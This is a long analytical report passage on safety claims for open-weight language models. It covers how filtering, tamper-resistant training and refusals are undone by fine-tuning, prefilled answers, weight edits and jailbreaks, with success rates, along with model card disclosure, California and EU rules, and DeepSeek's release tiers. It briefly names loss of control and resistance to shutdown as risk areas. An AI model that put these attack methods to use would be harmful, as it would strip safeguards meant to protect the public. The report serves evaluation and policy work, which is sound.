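Two studies from 2026 tried to make filtering stronger, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods worked better on larger models.

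In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the ordinary training data and used some of them in a separate step, taken after every 50 ordinary ones, that raised the model's error on medical text. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to fine-tune a model on before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

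| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Restoring the larger model after suppression took about 20 times as many tokens as after document filtering alone, but that total, 2.09 million, is only about 0.01 percent of what the model saw in pretraining. The table also shows that a large effect before tampering doesn't imply equal resistance to tampering. Token filtering looked hundreds of times stronger than document filtering in Rathi and Radford's compute comparison, but undoing it here took only about twice as many tokens as undoing document filtering.

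An attacker needed 100,000 tokens of training to undo document filtering by this measure, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 300 million. The two studies used different subjects, models and tests. A model may also learn to predict the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns enough facts to answer questions. A developer who reports how much training a filter withstood should therefore also define what counts as undoing it.

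### Training that resists further training

Some tamper-resistant training methods are meant to make an attacker's fine-tuning ineffective. Others are meant to make the model lose its general abilities if someone trains it to be harmful.

Developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands of training steps or more, but Casper and colleagues found that outside testers had confirmed resistance to only several hundred at best. One reason is that an attacker can keep training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ran the same harmful fine-tuning for longer than usual, at three learning rates. All 72 defended models ended up more harmful than they were at release. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished within 0.013 points of the undefended model on a harmfulness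 scale from 0 to 1.

There were exceptions. One defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities. That damage matters because an attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still competent enough to help.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. It tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and searched for the best settings for each attack. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. The TAR defence lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 18 percent on the knowledge test even before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the original.

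An attacker may not need to train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that prefilling and weight-editing attacks against TAR and another defence succeeded 16 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model and test. Both defences had left the harmful knowledge in the weights. At present, a developer can honestly claim that tamper-resistant training delayed particular attacks by a stated number of steps, but not that it prevents the removal of safeguards.

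### Why claims of inability expire

People keep finding better ways to use the same weights, just as they keep finding better attacks on refusals. Let M_t be the tools and training methods that exist at time t. The most that anyone can get out of weights w is then

K_t(w) = max over m in M_t of ability(w, m)

New methods join this set and old ones rarely disappear, so K_t(w) can rise but hardly ever falls. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with a basic browser and command line, but Wallace and colleagues note that other researchers had already got better hacking results by having a model delegate parts of a task to other agents. Better search tools could also weaken a claim based on data filtering, though Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether large filtered models search for specialist information as well as unfiltered ones.

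Comparisons with other models go out of date for a different reason. "Comparable to existing open-weight models" refers to the models available on a particular day. As stronger models come out, the older model looks safer by comparison, even if new tools have made it more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level, so they want developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

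A reference model can also become a poor guide to current abilities. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks in 2025. About a year later, Kimi K3 completed the British and American institutes' simulated attack once. The two simulations aren't directly comparable, but a new model that matched o3 at hacking would no longer be near the frontier. If a new model exceeded o3, its developer would need a new argument that it was below High.

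The weights of gpt-oss are public, so anyone with the expertise and computing power can repeat OpenAI's tests with newer tools. OpenAI can then correct its claim if the results no longer support it.

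## How a model card should state the conditions of a claim

Most people who rely on a safety claim read it in a model card or technical report, without seeing the tests behind it. Developers of open-weight models differ widely in how many test conditions they include there, and some include no safety results.

### What developers publish now

In its gpt-oss card, OpenAI accepts that tests of open weights should ideally "reflect the range of ways that downstream actors can modify the model". It put its refusal tests under the heading "Default Safety Performance", from which a careful reader can infer that they cover the unaltered model. The tests include direct requests, known jailbreaks and attempts to override the system message, but no changed templates or prefilled answers. OpenAI therefore tested refusals at level 1 and dangerous capability at level 5, but nothing at the levels between.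 Outside testers later found that prefilling the final answer made gpt-oss-120b produce harmful content on every request they tried.

OpenAI also reports that the gpt-oss models are worse than its closed model o4-mini at stopping users from overriding the system message. A business that runs gpt-oss may therefore get less protection from a safety prompt than OpenAI gets with o4-mini. This disclosure is useful because businesses might otherwise assume that safety prompts work as well on gpt-oss as on o4-mini.

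Thinking Machines reports two refusal tests for Inkling, which scored 98.6 percent on StrongREJECT and 78.0 percent on the adversarial part of FORTRESS. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes the second test as 500 adversarial prompts written by experts, each with its own list of four to seven grading questions. Scale AI, which built the test, says the full set has more than 1,010 prompts, 500 of them public. The Inkling card gives the model's reasoning effort, but not which prompts were used, the access level, the decoding settings or the scoring rule. Thinking Machines also distributes a full-size and a compressed copy of the weights without stating which one it tested.

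The card includes scores for eight other models. Higher is evidently better in each column below, and the last column covers harmless requests.

| Model | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 98.6 | 78.0 | 95.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.5 | 71.3 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.8 | 65.6 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.6 | 36.0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5 | 82.4 | 98.1 |
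| Claude Fable 5 | 98.7 | 96.0 | 55.1 |

All nine models scored between 98.0 and 99.8 percent on StrongREJECT, so a high score hardly distinguishes one model from another. Their scores on FORTRESS ranged from 36.0 to 96.0 percent. OpenAI's recent models nearly all pass its older refusal test, so the company planned to stop publishing the results. A refusal score also needs a result for harmless requests beside it because, as the last column shows, Claude Fable 5 did best on the adversarial prompts but by far the worst on the benign ones.

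The name of a test can mislead. The test OpenAI calls StrongReject takes requests from OpenAI's own refusal test, adds a known jailbreak and grades the answers against OpenAI's policy. A score on that test and Inkling's 98.6 percent may measure quite different things.

Thinking Machines is more careful when it gives advice than when it reports numbers. It discloses that Inkling sometimes complies with role-play and indirectly worded requests, and it tells businesses to add filters instead of relying on refusals alone.

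### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filter

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025, and its safety results appeared in *Nature* that September. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) describes DeepSeek as the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on its models' safety risks. The results are unusually useful to people who run the model themselves because they cover it with and without DeepSeek's external safeguards.

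*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how those safeguards work. Software compares each user message with a list of keywords. If a message matches, the software sends the question and answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven safety rules. DeepSeek-V3 judges whether the answer breaks any of the rules, and the service can then withdraw the answer.

The researchers wrote 20 test questions on each of 28 sensitive topics, in both Chinese and English, for a total of 1,120. They asked the questions first without jailbreaks, then with jailbreaks drawn at random from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or rejected. The table gives percentages.

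| Setup | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, plain | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's safeguards | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |

Jailbreaks appear to make R1 safer when its safeguards are on, since the unsafe share falls from 8.5 to 4.3 percent, but they more than triple the unsafe share when the safeguards are off. A model card that reported only the results with safeguards would have misled self-hosters about the effect of jailbreaks.

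These figures imply that DeepSeek's safeguards stop about 95 percent of R1's unsafe answers to jailbreaks, but only 66 percent of its unsafe answers to plain questions. Perhaps the jailbreak texts contain more of the listed keywords, though the paper includes no test of this.

After testing plain questions in 50 languages, the researchers conclude that R1's open weights have "a moderate level of safety standard". That may be fair for plain questions, but R1 alone gave unsafe answers to 85.9 percent of the jailbroken ones. The paper's conclusion needed the condition "when nobody tries to get around its refusals".

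### What the cards leave out

Z.ai published less than any of these developers. CAISI notes that the company reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2's safeguards, resistance to hijacking or hacking ability. Making no safety claims avoids making misleading ones, but it leaves users entirely dependent on outside testers. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models also omit tests with altered weights. They warn that without common tests of this kind, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that score well.

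The table compares what the four developers disclosed about their refusal tests.

| Condition | gpt-oss | Inkling | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access level | Implied by the tests | Not stated | Implied by the tests | No results |
| Decoding settings | Not stated | Reasoning effort only | Not stated | No results |
| Outside safeguards | "Default" model | Not stated | With and without | No results |
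| Attack | Known jailbreaks | Benchmark names only | 2,232 jailbreaks | No results |
| Grading | Models applying OpenAI's policy | Not stated | GPT-4o, three labels | No results |

None of the four states the access level outright. DeepSeek gives a temperature and top-p for its capability tests but not for its safety tests. The testers must have known most of the missing details, so including them would have taken very little effort.

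### A form for a claim

A card could state a safety claim in nine parts: the six from the start of the report, a separate list of active safeguards, the conditions that would void the claim, and a date. The third column below gives these parts for the bare DeepSeek-R1 under jailbreaks, as far as the published details allow.

| Part | What to state | DeepSeek-R1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The behaviour, and the kinds of request | Avoiding unsafe answers on 28 sensitive topics |
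| Exact configuration | Files, number format, template, system prompt, decoding settings, reasoning mode | Model name only |
| Access level | Every control the attacker had | User message (implied) |
| Safeguards active | Trained refusals, safety prompts and filters, listed separately | Trained refusals |
| Attacker effort | Attack classes, number of variants, tries per request, time | Random choice from 2,232 jailbreaks; tries not stated |
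| Counting rule | Text graded, judge, judge's error rates, treatment of repeated tries | Share of answers GPT-4o labelled unsafe |
| Result with uncertainty | Failures, total, and interval | 85.9 percent; no interval |
| Voiding conditions | Changes that take a user outside the claim | None stated |
| Date | When the test took place, and on which version | Published September 2025; test date not stated |

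CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is a good example of how to state the configuration. CAISI states where it got the weights, which number format it ran and why, and which models had outside filters. But for several settings, including temperature and top-p, it reports only that it followed the developer's recommendations. If Z.ai changes those recommendations, later readers may not be able to tell what CAISI ran, so a card should print the values themselves.

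A developer can also publish checksums for the weights and the template. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. Users can then check whether they have the files the developer tested, which would expose a tampered template or an unannounced compressed copy. Customers of a hosting company who can't inspect the files would still have to trust the host.

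The counting rule should specify whether the judge saw the model's reasoning. On HarmBench, R1 alone got a safety score of 35.0 percent, or 58.0 percent with its reasoning hidden. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes much of the poor HarmBench result to copyright requests, such as requests for song lyrics. A model card should therefore break down a score for "harmful requests" by topic, because a reader worried about weapons learns little from a model's willingness to print lyrics.

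A list of the conditions that void a safety claim is most useful when it includes numbers. A business that reads "Without our filter, unsafe answers rise from 4 to 86 percent under jailbreaks" can see how much protection it would lose by removing the filter. It would learn almost nothing from "Results may differ in other configurations," which is true of every model. If the developer didn't test a change, it can list the change as untested.

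When the weights are downloadable, a model card should list the result for the highest access level tested first. Someone who reads only the first line will then see the result least likely to falsely reassure them.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose a model passes a test without giving a single harmful answer. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because the tester may have been lucky. If a share p of all requests of this kind would succeed, the chance of seeing no success in n independent requests is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

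(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution for large n is close to

p ≈ 3 / n

If a model has no failures on n test requests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on its failure rate, at the 95 percent confidence level. For the 179 requests in ClearHarm, the set used in the large study of prefilled answers, the bound would be 3/179, or about 1.7 percent.

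| Requests, all without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 179 | 1.7% |
| 520 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A developer who wants to claim a failure rate below one in a thousand needs about 3,000 requests without a failure. A model that fails on almost one request in ten could still show no failures in 30 requests.

The bound holds only for the tested configuration and for requests like those in the test. Llama-3 8B passed 520 requests in its own template, which put the upper bound at 0.6 percent, but half of its answers were harmful without the template. The calculation was still correct, because it covered only the model with its template. A larger test in that template would have lowered the bound without revealing the weakness.

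The formula also assumes that the requests are a random sample, which benchmarks almost never are. If many of the requests are variations on a few ideas, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent requests would. Trying each of 179 requests ten times produces 1,790 answers but doesn't add any requests to the sample, so the bound on the share of requests that succeed within ten tries remains 1.7 percent.

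Judges can also miss harmful answers. If the judge detects a fraction TPR of them, the bound becomes approximately 3 / (n × TPR). With a judge that detects 80 percent, the bound for 179 requests rises from 1.7 to 2.1 percent.

A model card that reports zero successful attacks also has to give the number of trials. CAISI found that public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, but it doesn't give the number of test scenarios, so readers can't tell how high the true hijacking rate could be. The upper bound on that rate would be about 5 percent with 60 independent scenarios and about 0.5 percent with 600.

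Results with some failures need an interval as well. If Inkling's 78.0 percent on FORTRESS were a simple pass rate over 500 prompts, its 95 percent interval would run from about 74 to 81 percent. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 77.6 percent in the same card. That difference would be two prompts, far too few to call either model safer.

### Rewriting one claim

Imagine the following sentence on a download page:

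> DeepSeek V4 Pro refuses 98.6 percent of harmful requests.

The sentence is invented, but the number is the StrongREJECT score in Inkling's card. The word "refuses" isn't justified, because Thinking Machines doesn't say whether the score is a refusal rate or an average grade. "Harmful requests" is much too broad. In the same card, the model scores 36.0 percent on FORTRESS's adversarial prompts, so its behaviour depends heavily on which harmful requests it gets and how they are worded.

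The sentence also doesn't mention attacks. FAR.AI's three attacks on this model succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time, so a reader who assumed the 98.6 percent covered people trying to misuse the model would be badly wrong.

Nor does the sentence say who is running the model, although people can use it through DeepSeek's API or on their own machines. The evidence supports a different claim for each. For the API, an honest version would be:

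> In a test published in May 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on DeepSeek's API blocked all direct requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. But a public jailbreak in the user message succeeded every time, and a prefilled answer succeeded 99.6 percent of the time. The testers did not publish the number of requests. These results do not cover later versions of the model or changes to the API's safeguards.

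For the downloadable weights, it would be:

> DeepSeek-V4-Pro does not reliably refuse harmful requests from people who try to get around its refusals. Attacks that succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time on DeepSeek's API will also work on self-hosted copies. This claim is not based on tests with an altered template or altered weights, which could produce worse results. No update can fix copies that people have already downloaded. Businesses that offer the model to the public should add filters and test them together with the model.

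The good result for direct requests appears only in the first version, because DeepSeek's API may have filters that contributed to it, and self-hosters wouldn't have those filters. The attack results appear in both versions because they carry over to self-hosted copies.

Neither version uses the benchmark scores. A card could list both, 98.6 and 36.0, with their source and date, but it couldn't attribute them to hosted or self-hosted use unless Thinking Machines disclosed how it ran the model.

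The date matters because DeepSeek has since released V4 Pro 0813, so a customer who reads the May result today may be using a different model under nearly the same name.

A card can state a claim's conditions and still be readable. The first line for V4 Pro could be "Refuses plain harmful requests on DeepSeek's API, but is easy to jailbreak", which is about as short as the invented claim. The full form could go below it for readers who need it.

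### What California requires

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, forbids a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. The section exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the whole act, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the act, deploying a model includes making it available to others to modify or copy, which covers publishing its weights.

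Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning. The model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

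A claim about refusing weapons requests could therefore fall under the ban, but a claim about refusing to write phishing e-mails usually would not. Claims about helping a human hacker may also fall outside it, because the part on cyberattacks concerns models acting without meaningful oversight.

The act doesn't define "misleading". Suppose a covered developer knew that a simple prefill defeated its model's refusals on nearly every weapons request, but advertised only the refusal rate in the default configuration. It would have trouble arguing that the omission was reasonable, though a court might accept the argument. A developer that named the configuration and disclosed the prefill result would have a much stronger defense.

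California also requires the developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and a model card can serve as one. The report must include the release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The template, decoding settings and access level used in tests aren't on the list, so a card can meet these requirements and still leave readers unable to interpret its refusal rates.

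The penalties are limited too. In AGORA's copy, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to all frontier developers, but the clause on fines names only large ones. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

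The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer's argument that its weights add nothing to existing open-weight models may be informative, but it doesn't by itself meet this exclusion, because those models are also foundation models.

### What the European Code of Practice asks

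The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which they can meet by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance in other ways. It says enforcement starts on 2 August 2026 and can include requests for information, access to models and recalls.

The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the text and a statement from its chairs, who assumed that about 5 to 15 developers would fall under it. Developers who sign commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and to reporting their measures and processes to the EU's AI Office.

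One of the chapter's opening principles comes close to requiring tests in users' own configurations. Under it, risk assessment should take account of the reasonably foreseeable system around the model, other software that may incorporate it, and the computing power available when it runs, because these can change how well safety measures work. For an open-weight model, self-hosting without filters is clearly foreseeable. A developer who relied on tests of a filtered service to justify releasing the weights would have difficulty reconciling that with the principle. However, the principle guides how to read the Code's commitments and doesn't list particular settings to test.

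Reports to the AI Office don't necessarily help the people who run the model. The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) is closer to their needs because it asks developers to keep model documentation up to date and to give relevant information to companies that build the model into their own systems. But the Act exempts many free and open-source models from these documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A hospital that downloads a smaller open-weight model may therefore have no right under these provisions to learn how the developer tested it.

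METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on the Code and SB 53 to show how one document, written for a hypothetical developer, could serve both. It has separate parts for the contents of model reports and for updating them. The nine-part form would fit into such a report and supply the test conditions that California's list leaves out.

### Does the detail help attackers?

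The form covers the class of attack, the access and effort it requires, and its success rate, but not its wording. A developer might object that listing what defeats a model's safeguards gives attackers a guide, but a reader who learns that prefilling worked 99.6 percent of the time still has to write or find a prefill.

The disclosure saves an attacker some time by showing which method to try first. But anyone with the weights can try every common method in private, and FAR.AI developed each of its three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in two and a half hours or less. The businesses that use the model gain more from the disclosure, because without it they may not know they need a filter.

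The argument for delaying disclosure is stronger when a developer can repair the weakness. Struppek and colleagues report that FAR.AI tells developers about weaknesses they can patch, and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. A company can fix its hosted service before it publishes the details. Once users have downloaded the weights, waiting leaves honest users uninformed without fixing anything, so the best time to find and repair a weakness is before release.

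Some details should stay private, such as a working jailbreak or the steps of weapons development where a model gives the most help. California allows developers to redact their published reports to protect public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A model card could likewise give the attack class and success rate while withholding the text of the attack.

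### Can small developers afford it?

Filling in the form takes little work because most of it records choices the tester has already made. Testing software can save the template, system prompt and decoding settings automatically. The extra tests add expense, but basic ones are affordable. Running 179 requests in five configurations with ten tries each produces 8,950 answers. At 500 tokens per answer and a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, they would cost about $9, plus the cost of grading.

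Running good attacks and testing a model with its safeguards removed take skilled people, and the malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI did on gpt-oss assumed a computing budget of at least a million dollars. A small developer can't match that, but it can honestly write "not tested" at no expense, or say "We tested refusals in the default configuration only and make no claim about any other."

Both sets of rules are already lighter for smaller companies. California requires risk summaries only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized firms. But a company's revenue is a poor guide to how capable its models are. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, well below California's threshold, yet the company's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it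 came out.

Competition is the harder problem for small developers. A card full of "not tested" may look worse than a rival's card that doesn't mention safety at all, and a ban on misleading statements gives cautious lawyers another reason to prefer leaving safety out. Large frontier developers in California have to publish their summaries, but smaller ones can say nothing about safety unless their customers ask for the form and treat every missing entry as "not tested".

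## Deciding whether to release the weights

A model card can accurately describe a dangerous model, so the decision to publish the weights needs its own argument. Publishing them also removes protections the developer would otherwise have. Its external filters stay on its servers and can't screen what users run elsewhere, and it can no longer fix or withdraw the copies users have downloaded.

An argument for publishing a model's weights has to hold for as long as people keep copies, including against attacks and tools that don't exist yet, while an argument for hosting the model only has to hold until the next review.

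This gives a developer a reason to host a model for a while first. Suppose the model has a serious undiscovered problem with probability q, a hosted trial would reveal the problem with probability s, and publishing the weights with the problem would cause harm H. On average, the trial then prevents

q × s × H

of harm, which the developer can compare with the cost of the delay. If q is 5 percent and s is 40 percent, the trial prevents 2 percent of H. But this assumes that the developer would hold the weights back if it found the problem. If it will publish on a fixed date whatever it learns, the trial prevents very little, apart from what defenders can do with the extra time.

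### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, which sets conditions for publishing weights. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company set these conditions because it has less control over how people use a model once they can download it. DeepSeek therefore approves hosted service and open weights separately, so it can approve a model for the API but not for download.

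The policy's present status is unclear. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had gone from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, but gives no reason for the removal. It describes the policy from copies that other users had saved. DeepSeek may only be correcting the text, but until the company republishes it, nobody should treat the details as a firm commitment.

DeepSeek's policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation here means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale, or swaying important decision-makers. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or switch off the model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) lists three questions that testers answer in each area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in the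 release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, the testers evaluate the model again with the service's guardrails off.

A model's tendencies matter more in some of these areas than in others. Once the weights are public, its tendency not to attack networks provides little protection, but a low tendency to resist shutdown is still useful because people who run the model themselves have reason to keep that tendency low.

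DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. It compares them separately in each risk area, not by overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with mediocre general scores can therefore still reach the top tier for hacking.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Needed before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
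|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

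The red lines mark risks that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. DeepSeek takes them from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which sets five across the four areas. Each one describes where someone deploys the model, who poses the threat and what ability the model would add. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

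Two further requirements would improve on current practice. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that at L2 DeepSeek must prioritise mitigations that still work after release. That should favour keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data over adding filters. DeepSeek must also state in each model card which risk areas it assessed, summarise the results, including those of outside tests, and explain why it released the model. None of the four developers compared in the previous section includes all of this in its card.

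### Gaps in the policy

A model can still refuse requests after the guardrails around it are switched off. Press accounts describe DeepSeek switching off these guardrails for testing, but none mentions training the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A model that still refuses weapons questions would score low for ability and might be placed in a lower tier than it should. If DeepSeek does remove refusals before it sets the tier, it should say so in the republished policy, because the scheme depends on removing them.

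Outsiders would also have trouble checking an L3 decision. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. METR had the same problem when OpenAI would not share its threshold for "High" capability.

DeepSeek's committee for approving releases has at least seven members, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek can invite outside experts when it considers them necessary. It requires the safety evaluation teams to be independent of the release management teams, but some of the committee's voters will have products that depend on the result. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep voluntary commitments of this kind when safety conflicts with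 commercial interests.

A model's tier can also change when other companies release models. Suppose DeepSeek holds back a model in January because it matches the best closed models at hacking. If an American company releases one that is much better at hacking in March, DeepSeek's model drops from L3 to L2 and no longer needs a documented safety margin, although it is as dangerous as before. It would still need a red-line analysis, so preventing a dangerous release would depend mostly on the red lines.

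### Staged access

Thinking Machines has a looser rule. At each step, it aims to "choose the most open option the evidence supports", and it uses what it learns from one release to decide on the next. Thinking Machines describes several kinds of access between a closed model and a free download:

- API access for a small group, such as defenders who need time to patch their systems
- monitored API access for the public, which shows how people try to misuse the model
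- hosted fine-tuning, where customers train the model but the weights stay on the provider's servers
- direct access to the weights for vetted safety researchers

Hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than an ordinary API because customers can train away the model's refusals, but the provider can still monitor what they do and end their access. Thinking Machines says this option captures most of the benefits of openness. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it runs Tinker, a hosted fine-tuning service, but the reasoning is sound for customers who mainly want to adapt a model to their own data.

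The stages don't have to end in a download, because a model might stay at one stage indefinitely or move forward only when defences have improved. This is the main difference from a simple delay, but it also makes the rule hard to enforce. Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify each step or what should stop one, and it plans to publish more detailed criteria. Until then, the company decides for itself whether the evidence supports moving to the next stage.

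Moonshot AI uploaded Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, eleven days after the hosted launch and a day ahead of schedule, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). The British and American institutes had just reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

The release may still have been right. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the same assessment rated the top Chinese models well behind the top American ones in offensive hacking. Moonshot could have read this as a reason to go ahead. But eleven days left little time to find problems, and a company that intends to act on what it finds would not normally bring the date forward after a critical result. If K3 matched the strongest open-weight model at hacking, DeepSeek's policy would have placed it in at least L2,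 and Moonshot would have needed a red-line analysis and committee approval before publishing.

### "No worse than what is already available"

The usual argument for release is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. Let S be the set of models that anyone can download, and H(S) the harm to expect from their misuse. The marginal risk of publishing a new model w is

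H(S ∪ {w}) − H(S)

If S already contains a model that is just as capable and just as easy to strip of its refusals, the difference should be small, because a criminal who can't get w will use the other model. Thinking Machines released Inkling largely on this basis.

Some people extend the argument to models that are better than anything available. A senior engineer at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the most advanced Chinese models changes little. The engineer said that most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, which has the computing power, already has stronger models. This may be right about threats to a state, but it is much less convincing about fraud or a break-in at one hospital, where a single copy of the model could be enough and an attacker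 could rent the hardware to run it.

Webster's better version of the point is that a dangerous attack takes skill, money and motive as well as a model. When Anthropic used Claude Mythos to find serious software flaws, it also had a team of security experts and a frontier company's computing power. So the question is whether any attackers have everything except a good enough model. Webster's answer is "Maybe and maybe not", and nobody seems to have the evidence for a firmer one.

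The main objection to marginal-risk arguments is that they let the baseline creep upwards. Suppose every developer counts its model as comparable to the strongest open-weight model if it scores within 3 points of it on a hacking test. Ten releases could then raise the baseline by 30 points, even though none raised it by more than 3.

A stricter rule would prevent this in theory. DeepSeek's L1 tier only admits models weaker than the strongest one available, so they can't raise the maximum. But test scores are too noisy to enforce the rule exactly. If the strongest model truly solves 50 percent of hacking tasks and a new one truly solves 53 percent, the new one will still score lower on a 100-task test about three times in ten, assuming the two results are independent. DeepSeek would then put the stronger model in L1.

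The baseline also depends on the least careful developer. Once Moonshot had published K3, every other company could compare its own model with K3, however little caution had gone into that release. Each company can truthfully argue that holding back alone would achieve little, even as the combined risk from their releases grows.

DeepSeek's policy addresses part of this problem. Its assessors must record both the marginal and cumulative risk a model contributes, and the red lines don't depend on what competitors do. But the red-line analysis only starts at L2. If the strongest open-weight model had already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would be in L1, and DeepSeek could release it after an ordinary assessment unless that assessment itself found the risk unacceptable.

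Releasing a new model's weights could add risk even when a more dangerous model is already on the internet, if the new one is smaller, cheaper to run or easier to adapt. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, how easily it can be customised, or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. The company calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". That seems the right standard. To have a good case for release, a developer must show that the marginal risk is low and also argue that the total risk is tolerable.

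### Whether refusal training is worth doing

Critics of refusal training for open-weight models think it is pointless because anyone can remove it. There is strong evidence that people can. FAR.AI removed it from Llama models with only 51 training examples. Thinking Machines doesn't dispute this and concludes that refusals can't serve as "a durable safeguard" for open weights.

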